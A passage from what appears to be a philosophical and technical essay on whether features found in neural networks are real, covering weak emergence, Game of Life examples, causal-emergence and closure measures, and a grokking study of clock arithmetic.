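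Some disputes about features may be of this kind, such as the choice between two dictionaries when each is easy to compute from the other. But Wallace's realism about fluids depends on the derivation, and interpretability researchers seldom have one. They usually know that a macro-level description summarises many activations, but not whether it follows rules of its own.

### What a pattern's reality might be relative to

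To call a pattern's reality relative can mean several different things, some more damaging than others.

Which patterns count as real may depend on how much noise someone will tolerate. Dennett's Jones and Brown tolerate different amounts, and setting the penalty $\lambda$ in an SAE involves the same kind of choice. This relativity is mild, because once the tolerance is stated, which patterns meet it is a matter of fact.

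How compressible a pattern is may depend on the code used to describe it. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) acts as such a code because it scores each description, and it penalizes "blue square" less than "blue" and "square" together. The invariance theorem doesn't remove this dependence, because it applies to general-purpose languages and a penalty on total activation strength is not one.

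It may be relative to a dataset, as when a patch of plain blue rescues Anna's dictionary. No amount of extra data of the same kind would help, because the inputs have to differ in the right way.

Finally, it may be relative to an observer with limited senses, time and computing power. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a pattern can pass Dennett's test even if nobody could ever use it. Ladyman and Ross accounted for this by measuring the running time of the shortest program instead of its length, and by asking what a physically possible device could compute. The observer can also be the later layers of the network itself, in which case the choice between Anna's latents and Ben's does not depend on anybody's interests.

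## Weak emergence and whether it applies to trained networks

Dennett's test is whether the data have a short description. Philosophers who study emergence instead ask whether someone who knew everything about the micro level could work out the macro level from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, emergent things depend on the things beneath them and are also autonomous from them. These conditions are in tension. A tornado, for example, consists entirely of air and water, so it is hard to see how it could be autonomous from them.

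Some philosophers accept strong emergence, in which a whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) called this "uncomfortably like magic" and saw no sign that science needed it. He proposed weak emergence, which adds no such powers.

### Only by simulation

Bedau calls a macrostate $P$ of a system $S$ weakly emergent if and only if $P$ can be derived from the system's microdynamic $D$ and external conditions, but only by simulation. The microstates of $S$ are the intrinsic states of its parts, and its macrostates are structural properties that consist wholly of microstates. The microdynamic is the rule that governs how the microstates change over time. The external conditions are whatever comes from outside the system, which is only the starting state if the system is closed and deterministic, and otherwise includes incoming parts and chance events.

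Simulating a system means applying $D$ one step at a time and seeing whether $P$ appears. The alternative is a short-cut, such as a formula that gives a distant state directly. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* gives the example of Spreading Life, a simple relative of the Game of Life in which a dead cell comes alive if any of its eight neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. After $t$ steps, a single living cell has grown into a square with sides of $2t+1$ cells. We can use this formula to calculate that the sides will be 2,001 cells long at step 1,000 without simulating the first 999 steps, so the square is not weakly emergent.

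The Game of Life itself is less obliging. Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, shown here with its first step:

```
. X X        X X X
X X .   →    X . .
. X .        X X .
```

The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, while two dead cells with three living neighbours come alive. Each further step is just as easy to calculate, but the pattern soon becomes a spreading mess that throws off gliders. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, when the debris settles down in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow for ever was to run it, so he counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

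Bedau admits that he has no proof that a short-cut is impossible here, and relies on experience. The Game of Life can contain a universal computer, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But this doesn't rule out a short-cut for any particular pattern. For the R pentomino, a very short program gives the right answer, because it only has to print "it stops". That is no more a real short-cut than sending the letter "F" is a real compression of Dennett's frame F. A short-cut has to belong to a method that also works for other patterns, because without some such condition Bedau's definition would have no content.

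The definition does at least exclude easy cases, such as the shape of a circle. No single point on the circle has a shape, but the circle's shape follows directly from the points' equal distance from the centre. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, argues that definitions in terms of wholes and parts count too many ordinary properties as emergent, and he also uses the incompressibility of a simulation as the criterion instead.

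### Is weak emergence only in the mind?

People do the deriving, so weak emergence might seem to be a fact about people. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) answers three versions of this objection. One is that emergence would be a feature of the world only if the whole had irreducible causal powers over its parts. Another is that people call something emergent when they don't know a simpler explanation. The third is that an explanation is complex only by human standards.

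Bedau replies that weak emergence is a complex pattern in the causal structure of the micro level, which exists whether or not anyone studies it. If the interactions between the parts are tangled enough, no explanation can skip steps and still show how the result came about. In earlier papers, he argues that a new Newton who found a short-cut would change only people's beliefs about what is weakly emergent, and that a calculator of unlimited speed and accuracy would still have to go through every step. He doesn't claim that weakly emergent patterns have downward powers, since he thinks all causation happens among the parts.

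This is a good answer to the charges of ignorance and human weakness, but it doesn't remove every kind of relativity. Bedau accepts that a property may be weakly emergent relative to one choice of micro level and not another, and that weak emergence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is to avoid simulation.

Thorén and Gerlee (2010) raise a different problem in *Weak Emergence and Complexity*. If a short-cut must be true, complete and accurate about every intermediate step, then no system has one, because an account that skips a step is incomplete. If looser short-cuts count, then any macro-level regularity is a short-cut, and only systems without such regularities can be weakly emergent.

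We can work out that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally after 4,000 steps, so its position is not weakly emergent. But the appearance of a glider from a random starting pattern may be weakly emergent.

Bedau's defence is that people usually learn macro-level laws by watching simulations rather than deriving them from the microdynamic. In a variant he calls 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Patterns quickly collapse into a few shapes that stay still or blink. Someone who knows this law can predict that a new pattern won't grow for ever, but the law came from observation. The defence only partly succeeds, because Bedau also holds that it doesn't matter which derivations anyone has found. If a proof of the law from the rule exists, it is a short-cut even if nobody writes it down.

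### Adding compressibility

In another variant, 2-2 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive now. Almost every starting pattern grows into what Bedau calls a random "slime" of living and dead cells. There is no known short-cut for working out the exact state of the slime, so Bedau counts it as weakly emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that a theory of emergence should leave out patternless states like this one, because they show no self-organisation and nothing about them calls for explanation.

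Berenstain therefore adds compressibility to the definition, so that $P$ is weakly emergent if and only if it is algorithmically compressible and can be derived from $D$ and the external conditions, but only by simulation. She takes compressibility from Dennett. She also borrows Ladyman and Ross's requirements that a pattern be projectible and non-redundant, to keep compressibility from depending on how much noise someone tolerates.

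She illustrates compressibility with a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. The bit map takes 144 bits. Berenstain proposes to treat every cell as white unless the description says otherwise, and then to identify the black ones, which she says takes 29 bits. This leaves out the cost of saying which 28 cells are black. One bit can only distinguish two cells, and a separate address for each of 144 cells takes eight bits, so a plain list of addresses takes 224 bits, more than the bit map. A better code numbers all the possible ways to choose 28 cells and sends the number of the right one:

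$$\log_2 \binom{144}{28} \approx 99 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying that there are 28 black cells takes about seven more bits, for a total of 106. The grid is compressible, but compressing it saves 38 bits rather than 115.

The correction matters because Berenstain also says, wrongly, that any excess of white cells over black guarantees compression. With 71 black cells and 73 white, the same code takes about 147 bits for 144 cells. When the code does save bits, it is only because black cells are scarce, so scattering the 28 black cells at random would save just as much. A slime in which a third of the cells were alive would be compressible for the same reason, at about 0.92 bits per cell, so the new condition could let in the states it should exclude.

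Kolmogorov complexity, which Berenstain uses to make compressibility objective, makes this problem worse. Suppose a random ten-by-ten block of cells grows into a slime that covers a million cells. A program can reproduce the slime by storing the rule, the 100 bits of the starting block and the number of steps, then running the simulation. The program needs a few thousand bits at most, instead of a million. So every state that grows from a much smaller start is compressible, even if it looks patternless. The added condition excludes a random state only when the starting pattern was about as large and as random as the result.

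A limit on running time would fix the definition by requiring the short description to produce the state quickly, without replaying its history. "A glider here, pointing this way" meets this requirement because it gives the cells at once, whereas the program for the slime has to replay the whole history.

### Knowledge and being

Even with a better notion of compressibility, the definition may have no bearing on what exists. Wilson (2024) argues in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* that Bedau's appeal to incompressibility does not rule out reduction. Even if we can find out whether a pattern stops growing only by running a simulation, "having stopped growing" might still just mean having any one of a very long list of possible cell arrangements. Wilson has also argued, in a passage that Berenstain quotes, that the mere presence of a macro-level pattern does not show that it is autonomous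 in its being or its causal powers.

Wilson would ground weak emergence in a criterion such as the number of degrees of freedom (the independent quantities needed to specify a state) rather than in derivation. An ordinary object that obeys Newton's laws lacks some of the quantum degrees of freedom of its particles, such as spin, so it is distinct from them although it depends on them completely. Wilson thinks that gliders may qualify in a similar way. A glider's position, direction and phase are enough to predict its movement on an empty grid, and specifying them takes much less information than listing every cell.

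Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge come from the things known. Cantor proved that nobody can pair the whole numbers one-to-one with the real numbers, and this limit holds for every possible observer because of what the numbers are like. She argues that if no possible observer could derive a system's macrostate without simulation, this also reflects a fact about the system. She denies that the only options are to reduce the macrostate to its parts or to accept strong emergence.

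Her reply shows that the absence of a shortcut can be an objective fact, but not that the macrostate is anything over and above its parts. Bedau himself says that weakly emergent phenomena are reducible to the micro level in both their existence and their causes, and that they are autonomous only in how we have to explain them. This is compatible with features being real, since Wallace counts a fluid as real even though it, too, is nothing over and above its atoms.

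### Running a network

A forward pass, which is a single run of a network from input to output, fits Bedau's scheme fairly well. The activations are the microstates, the layers correspond to time steps, the weights determine the microdynamic and the input is the external condition. Let $P$ be the macrostate "after layer six, the activation has a large component along the direction for blue". Deriving $P$ by simulation means computing the first six layers.

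But this simulation is very short. A forward pass through the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 250 million per token, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second. According to Bedau, the mark of weak emergence is that predicting further ahead takes more computation, but a forward pass ends at the twelfth layer.

Deriving $P$ without the run would require a rule that leads from the input to the macrostate while leaving out most of the arithmetic. For example, someone who knows that the network trained on clock arithmetic adds hours on a twelve-hour clock can work out that 9 and 7 will give 4, without multiplying any weights. Whether this rules out weak emergence depends on how they know what the network does. If researchers have generalised from many runs, they have an empirical law, like the law of collapse in 3-3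 Life. If they have shown from the weights that the network must add, they have a short-cut in Bedau's sense, and the answer is not weakly emergent.

Whether the network has a direction for blue at all is a further question, because the answer depends on how the network responds to a whole range of inputs, not just one. Researchers who use SAEs answer such questions by running the network on millions of tokens, but needing so many runs may only be a limitation of the method. The weights determine how the network will respond to every input, and a better analysis might find the direction in them with few runs or none. By Bedau's own standard, the present need for runs doesn't make the direction weakly emergent.

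Weak emergence is therefore a poor test of whether a feature is real. A good macro-level explanation lets people predict what a network will do without following every number. If researchers can derive that explanation from the weights, it is the kind of short-cut that Bedau's definition excludes, so a feature could fail his test because it describes the network well. The better researchers understand a network in this way, the less of its behavior counts as weakly emergent.

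Language models also run repeatedly. They write one token per pass and add it to the next input, so a long answer may take thousands of passes. Running the model may be the only way to find out the ten-thousandth word. If so, that word would be weakly emergent, but we would learn little from that about the features inside each pass.

### Training as the simulation

Training is a more natural candidate for weak emergence. The system is the set of weights, and the microdynamic is the rule that adjusts them slightly after each batch of examples. The external conditions are the random starting weights and the training data, in the order it arrives. The macrostate could be that the finished network contains a direction for blue, or a circuit that completes sentences with the right name. Training takes many steps, each depending on the one before, as in the growth of the R pentomino.

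Weak emergence does not fit trained networks perfectly. In his later paper, Bedau starts from systems whose parts respond only to their neighbours, but the usual training method adjusts each weight using an error signal that depends on much of the rest of the network. His 1997 definition is easier to apply because it describes such locality as usual but does not require it.

Whether we can predict the result of training without simulating it depends on the model. If a model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, and training minimises its squared error, algebra gives the best weights in a single calculation. This shortcut does not work for a network with many nonlinear layers, but some coarse results of training such a network are still predictable. For example, scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's average error to its size and the amount of training data.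 They resemble the law of spreading slime in 2-2 Life, which lets us predict what sort of thing will happen but not the state of any particular cell. Similarly, a feature may be predictable even if the exact weights that produce it are not.

Even if a feature is weakly emergent from training, that tells us little about whether it is real. If someone copies the finished weights into a new file, the copy has never gone through training, but it computes exactly what the original computes on every input, so any feature in one is also in the other. Weak emergence from training concerns how a feature arose, and it would apply equally to an accidental pattern that the network never uses.

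### When the network works with the coarse variables

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a notion of emergence that bears more directly on features. It requires a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts its behaviour. The coarse variables must screen off the details beneath them, so that someone who knows the variables can't predict any better by also learning the details. A fluid's pressure and density screen off the details of its molecules in this way. This account does not require the macro level to be hard to derive, so a short-cut counts in favour of emergence rather than against it.

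Screening off has a simple form. Let $m$ be a full activation, $M(m)$ the macrostate to which it belongs, and $y$ something that the network does later. Then $M$ screens off the details if

$$P(y \mid m) = P(y \mid M(m))$$

Let $y$ be the answer that the network representing coloured shapes gives when asked for the colour. If "blue" is the right macrostate, every activation in it should lead to the same answer, whether the shape is a square or a circle. If blue squares and blue circles lead to different answers, $y$ depends on something that "blue" leaves out. The test is relative to $y$, because a network that doesn't use shape to name a colour may use it for another task.

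Krakauer and colleagues stress that trained networks differ from fluids. A fluid's properties arise from many simple, similar parts, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. A trained network, like a brain or an economy, has taken in a great deal of structure from its surroundings, and training has adjusted each weight individually. They call emergence in such systems "knowledge-in". It is harder to establish because good performance might come from a vast collection of separately learned responses. In the extreme case, a network with an internal variable for every regularity in its data would perform very well without any coarse-grained model.

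For this reason, they do not accept behaviour alone as evidence. One has to identify the coarse variables and show how the micro level supports them. The strongest evidence for what they call emergence through compression is that the system itself operates on the coarse variables and makes better inferences by doing so. A compact summary of the activations is not enough, because the network may not use it. They treat the model trained on Othello as a possible example, but think there is only weak evidence that it uses its internal board to choose legal moves.

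This standard makes precise the idea that the later layers can be the observer. If their output depends only on how blue something is, then all activations that represent the same degree of blue are one macrostate for the network itself.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In writing about language models, "emergence" often has a different meaning. Krakauer and colleagues trace this use to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if it is absent from smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

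Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later found that some such jumps disappear when researchers use a more gradual measure of success, although others have questioned how general this result is. For example, if each answer has three digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability and makes independent errors, the share of whole answers it gets right is the cube of its accuracy per digit.

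| Parameters | Whole answers right | Accuracy per digit that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

On these assumptions, accuracy per digit rises by about 19 percentage points with each doubling in size between the two smaller models, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. The apparent leap comes from counting an answer as wrong unless every digit is right.

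Even a genuine leap in performance would not show that a network had formed coarse variables. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may fail completely until someone adds the last missing piece, and that its sudden success is not a sign of emergence. Coarse variables also don't have to form suddenly. For example, a network could gradually come to rely on a rule for carrying digits while its accuracy rose smoothly.

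Krakauer and colleagues give more weight to a change in performance when it coincides with a change inside the network. As networks grow, their error on new examples sometimes falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Simple regression models can do the same, so the curve alone is weak evidence that a network has reorganised itself. But in work they cite, Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of an image network's weights changed at the peak. The variation in the weights went from falling off exponentially across directions to following a scale-free pattern. This is evidence that the network had reorganised itself, but it doesn't show which coarse variables, if any, the new organisation uses.

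## Formal measures of when a macro-level description stands on its own

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that a network's coarse variables screen off the details beneath them. This requires a test that doesn't depend on how neat the description looks, and several theorists have proposed calculations for this purpose. Most of these calculations start with a system that moves from state to state and a rule that groups those states into fewer macrostates, and measure what the grouping gains or loses.

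### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures how much difference a system's present state makes to its next one. An experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records what follows. Let $T_i$ be the probabilities of the next state after setting state $i$, and let $\bar{T}$ be the average of these over all $n$ settings. The effective information is

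$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D(T_i \,\|\, \bar{T}), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $D$ is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. EI is high when each state reliably leads to a different successor. Noise lowers EI, and so does convergence, where many states lead to the same successor.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random. The eighth state always leads back to itself. If each of the eight states is set equally often, every state is equally likely to come next, so $\bar{T}$ is 1/8 for every state. For each of the first seven states, $D$ is $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits, because setting one of them only rules out the eighth state as the successor. For the eighth state, $D$ is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The average is about 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55).

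We can group the seven states into one macrostate, "moving", and call the eighth "fixed". Each macrostate always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets the two equally often, EI is exactly 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain over the micro level causal emergence. The gain is larger in bigger systems of the same kind. With 999 random states and one fixed state, EI is about 0.01 bits at the micro level and still 1 bit at the macro level.

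Hoel compares this to sending messages down a noisy line. A sender who uses all eight states will often be misunderstood, because the system scrambles seven of them, while one who uses only "moving" and "fixed" can send one bit per step without error.

### The choice of interventions

The two scores come from different experiments. At the micro level, the experimenter sets the fixed state one time in eight, and at the macro level one time in two. With the same interventions at both levels, the difference disappears:

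| Share of interventions on the fixed state | Micro level | Macro level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, each of the seven random states gets 1/14 of the interventions. Each of the eight states then has a $D$ of exactly 1 bit.

This is a special case of a general result. With the same interventions, the macro level can score lower than the micro level but never higher, because grouping states discards distinctions and can't add information. In a variant that Hoel also describes, the seven states have different odds of leading to one another, and the micro level scores 0.81 bits while the macro level scores 1 bit. If half of the interventions go to the fixed state, the micro level scores about 1.15 bits, which is more than the macro level's 1 bit.

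Hoel acknowledges that choosing a macro model "warps" the distribution of interventions. His reply to the possible objection that the experimenter has then imposed the emergence on the system is that nature also puts systems into some states more often than others. In a neural network, the inputs do this. The data determine how often a layer receives "blue", so nobody has to choose that frequency. Setting every possible activation equally often makes little sense, because activations have no fixed upper limit and most lists of 768 numbers never arise from any text.

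The theory does not require noise, which matters because a forward pass is normally deterministic. Hoel describes six logic gates that score 2.43 bits when treated individually and 3 bits when suitably grouped. The score rises only because many of the gates' 64 joint states lead to the same next state.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, rebuilds the theory partly because critics had objected to the uniform interventions. It starts from two properties of a cause. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect without it. Their counterparts for a whole system are determinism, which noise lowers, and specificity, which convergence lowers. Hoel adds these and subtracts one, which gives

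$$CP = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \frac{I}{\log_2 n}$$

where $I$ is the information that the effects carry about the interventions. This is the old score without its reward for having many states.

In the eight-state example, the micro level now scores 0.18 and the macro level 1. If half of the interventions go to the fixed state, the micro level rises only to 0.33, so the macro level still scores higher, as Hoel intended. But the gain now comes from the division by $\log_2 n$. Both levels carry one bit, which is divided by three at the micro level and by one at the macro level. The new score is therefore higher for descriptions with fewer distinctions that make no causal difference. This is closer to measuring compression than Hoel would like, since the theory is meant to separate causal contributions from convenient summaries.

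The old theory also selected a single level. The new one follows a path of increasingly coarse groupings and measures what each adds to the one before, so the micro level's contribution still counts. Hoel discards any grouping that misdescribes the system, which he checks by starting a random walker at every state and comparing the two levels' predictions over five steps. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that critics had faulted the original search for the highest EI for ignoring such errors.

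The number of groupings to search grows from 4,140 for eight states to more than 50 trillion for twenty, so Hoel suggests approximations for larger systems.

Another of Hoel's examples shows that a macro description can be accurate without improving on the micro one. Eight states form two blocks of four, and the system jumps at random within its block. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 at the micro level to 1 at the macro level. Hoel then makes each state increasingly likely to stay the same. Once no state ever changes, the micro score is also 1, so the two blocks still describe the system perfectly but no longer raise the score.

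### Three kinds of closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call a macro level software-like if its future depends only on the macro level itself. For example, when a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the electrons in the transistors. The paper defines three forms of this independence.

Let $X_t$ be the micro-level state at time $t$ and $Z_t = f(X_t)$ its macrostate. The macro level has informational closure if the micro-level history adds nothing to a prediction of the macro-level future for someone who already knows the macro-level history:

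$$I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}}) = 0$$

This is screening off, with the macro level's own future as the thing to predict.

Causal closure is defined by grouping histories according to the odds they give for every macro-level future. Macro-level histories that give the same odds go in the same class, and micro-level histories are sorted by the same test. The macro level has causal closure if the two sets of classes match one to one, because every difference that matters to its future then appears in its own history. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level has causal closure exactly when it has informational closure. They add that the word "causal" is only justified if the micro-level description leaves out nothing relevant, a condition that neural networks meet unusually well.

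Two micro-level histories belong to the same class if they give the same probabilities for the micro-level future. Macro-level histories are grouped in the same way, using the macro-level future. A macro level is computationally closed if the system's micro-level class always determines its macro-level class.

A system with three states can show both the presence and the absence of closure. These are its chances of moving from one state to another:

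| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose we group a with b. The chance of leaving the group is 0.2 from either state, so knowing which one the system is in doesn't help predict whether it will leave. This grouping has informational and causal closure. If we group b with c instead, the chance of leaving is 0.1 from b and 0.3 from c. The chance now depends on which state the system is in, which the grouping hides, so this grouping lacks closure.

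Computational closure is weaker, as another of their examples shows. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. From state 1 or 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal chances, and from state 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal chances. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin tosses. The macro-level histories therefore form a single class, and computational closure holds trivially. But the current micro-level state determines the next letter, so a researcher who recorded only A and B would wrongly conclude that the sequence was unpredictable.

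Informational closure can hold even in uninformative cases, such as a grouping that puts every state into one macrostate or a component of pure noise. Rosas and colleagues therefore also compare what the closed levels compute, and treat levels like these as trivial.

One of their less trivial cases is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. It has $n$ units, each either on ($+1$) or off ($-1$). To store $m$ patterns, the designer sets the weight between units $i$ and $j$ to $w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$, where $p_i^\mu$ is the value of unit $i$ in pattern $\mu$. The total input to unit $j$ is then

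$$h_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i = \sum_{\mu=1}^{m} p_j^\mu Z^\mu, \qquad Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i$$

Each $Z^\mu$ measures how closely the current state resembles one stored pattern, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for its opposite. The probability of each next state depends on the current state only through these $m$ numbers. If a thousand units store five patterns, these five numbers predict the next state as well as the values of all thousand units do. Wallace relied on this kind of derivation for fluids. But it works here because the designer built the weights from the patterns, and training does not guarantee weights with that structure.

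The mathematics would also need some adapting for a forward pass. Rosas and colleagues assume a finite or countable set of states and the same statistics at every time step, whereas activations are practically continuous and each layer has its own weights. They also warn that the classes of histories are hard to estimate from data when the system is large.

### Prediction from less data

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, classify emergence by how the states of two theories relate. Let $\Phi$ be the coarse-graining, and let $E_{\text{micro}}$ and $E_{\text{macro}}$ be the rules that carry each theory's states forward in time. The macro theory emerges if, for every micro-level state $a$ in some range,

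$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a))$$

In other words, running the micro theory and then coarse-graining gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the macro theory. Carroll and Parola allow the match to be approximate. They distinguish four types:

| Type | How the levels relate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The equation holds, and the micro level needs no division into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
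| 1, local | Each macro-level part consists of its own local group of micro-level parts | The Earth's centre of mass |
| 2, nonlocal | Macro-level parts depend on scattered micro-level parts, or interact in ways that look nonlocal from below | Mental states, treaties |
| 3, augmented | The macro level contains something that the micro-level state does not fix | Strong emergence, roughly |

They count the macro-level things of Types 1 and 2 as real patterns in Dennett's sense, because these things allow good predictions from very little data. For example, astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit from the positions and momenta of the centres of mass of the Earth and the other bodies in the solar system, while ignoring nearly everything about the Earth's atoms. Most ways of discarding that much data would make prediction impossible, so the success of this one is a substantial fact about the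 atoms. The criterion also fits Dennett's chess machine better than his own criterion did, because it only requires a position on the board to lead to the right next position.

Type 1 requires each micro-level part to contribute to only one macro-level part. In superposition, a neuron contributes to many features, so the features would be Type 2 at best. Even Type 2 fits only loosely, because Carroll and Parola assume that the macro level has no more parts than the micro level, while a network in superposition has more features than neurons. They also leave open when real patterns exist and how to measure them.

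### Measurements on trained networks

It is hard to find applications of any of these measures to the inside of a trained network. The two below use a related idea, synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter. One practical score for a macro-level variable $V$ and parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is

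$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

which is how well $V$ predicts its own future, minus how well each part predicts it separately.

We can test $\Psi$ on a ring of cells that Rosas and colleagues use for another purpose. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each cell contributes to three cells in the next row, so whether the number of 1s in the row is odd or even never changes. If all starting rows are equally likely, a single cell reveals nothing about this, and $\Psi$ is 1 bit. But if 100 cells all hold copies of one unchanging bit, each cell reveals the bit by itself, and $\Psi$ is 1 − 100, or −99, even though the bit is clearly there. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that redundancy can make the score negative even when synergy is present. A low $\Psi$ is therefore no evidence that a feature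 is unreal.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked $\Psi$ during training. They took six systems with three-dimensional motion, such as the Lorenz attractor, and used a random rotation to turn each into a noisy ten-dimensional signal. A model with a fixed recurrent network, a trained bottleneck layer and a linear readout then had to predict the signal's next step. This model could handle new rotations and new systems, whereas a version without the bottleneck learned its training data but failed on both. They used a three-dimensional summary of the bottleneck as $V$ and the units of the recurrent network as the parts.

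Prediction error fell steadily during training, but $\Psi$ first fell and then rose, and networks that ended with a higher $\Psi$ tended to generalise better. Rajpal and Goodman interpret this as a shift from memorising to forming an emergent summary. But $\Psi$ can also rise because the separate units carry less redundant information about the summary. The network is also small and specialised, and its recurrent part stays fixed during training.

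Riedl and Rosas describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on several families of language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Attention heads are units that work in parallel inside an attention block. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the size of each head's output at every token, then measured synergy and redundancy in every pair of heads. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Randomly initialised networks did not have this arrangement, and disabling synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. This is good evidence that training organises the heads, but the measurements leave out the direction of each output, which is where interpretability researchers look for features.

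Hoel also cites his earlier work with Scythia Marrow and Eric Michaud, in which they found that EI changes as artificial networks learn. None of these studies tests whether SAE latents have closure.

### What the measures leave to the researcher

Once someone has specified a coarse-graining, a measure and a set of inputs or interventions, the network determines the result. For example, Liu and Zhang reduce two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. Three measures of how cohesive a network is all rise in one case and all fall in the other. Since both networks were reduced by the same amount, the difference comes from the networks themselves.

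Liu and Zhang also consider choosing whichever coarse-graining scores highest on the measure. They conclude that this makes the result less dependent on the observer but not independent, because someone still has to pick the measure and the coarse-grainings to consider. Several coarse-grainings may tie for the highest score. Approximate closure also requires someone to decide how large an error to accept, as Jones and Brown did with their bets.

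Anna's labels, one for colour and one for shape, sort coloured shapes into the same nine groups as Ben's single label. Closure depends only on the groups, so testing for it can't show that either dictionary is better as a whole. But a researcher can also test colour and shape separately. If each has closure from one layer to the next, the network carries two independent processes, which are easier to see with Anna's labels than with Ben's.

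A test of closure can show that a proposed grouping leaves something out, but it doesn't supply a better one, and a network has far too many possible groupings to try them all. So a researcher still has to think of testing colour, just as one had to think of looking for "my piece" in the Othello model.

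## Small networks whose structure can be checked against a known answer

Researchers who find a pattern in a language model usually have nothing to compare it with, because nobody knows what the model ought to contain. They can avoid this problem by studying a network trained on a simpler task, such as addition, where the correct procedures are known, or a board game, where the rules determine the position after every move. They can also build artificial activations from shapes they choose, then test whether a sparse autoencoder finds those shapes.

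### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network had one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and quickly got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the sums it hadn't trained on. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

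The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no sign that 7 comes after 6. The method it learned is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees and 9 + 7 = 4.

First, the network turns each number into a point on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. For 9 the angle is 270 degrees, which gives (0, −1). For 7 it is 210 degrees, which gives (−0.87, −0.5).

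Next, it combines the two points with a pair of identities from school trigonometry, in which $a$ and $b$ are the angles:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$
$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b$$

The results are −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

Finally, it scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The correct answer, 4, scores 1. Its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

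The neighbours come uncomfortably close, and on a clock of 113 hours they would score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation on several circles at once, with a different angle for each hour, and adds up the scores. Here is the effect on the small clock of adding a second circle on which each hour is 150 degrees:

| Candidate answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
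|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 9 or 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now wins by a full point. The trained network used five circles, and the formula for its scores is

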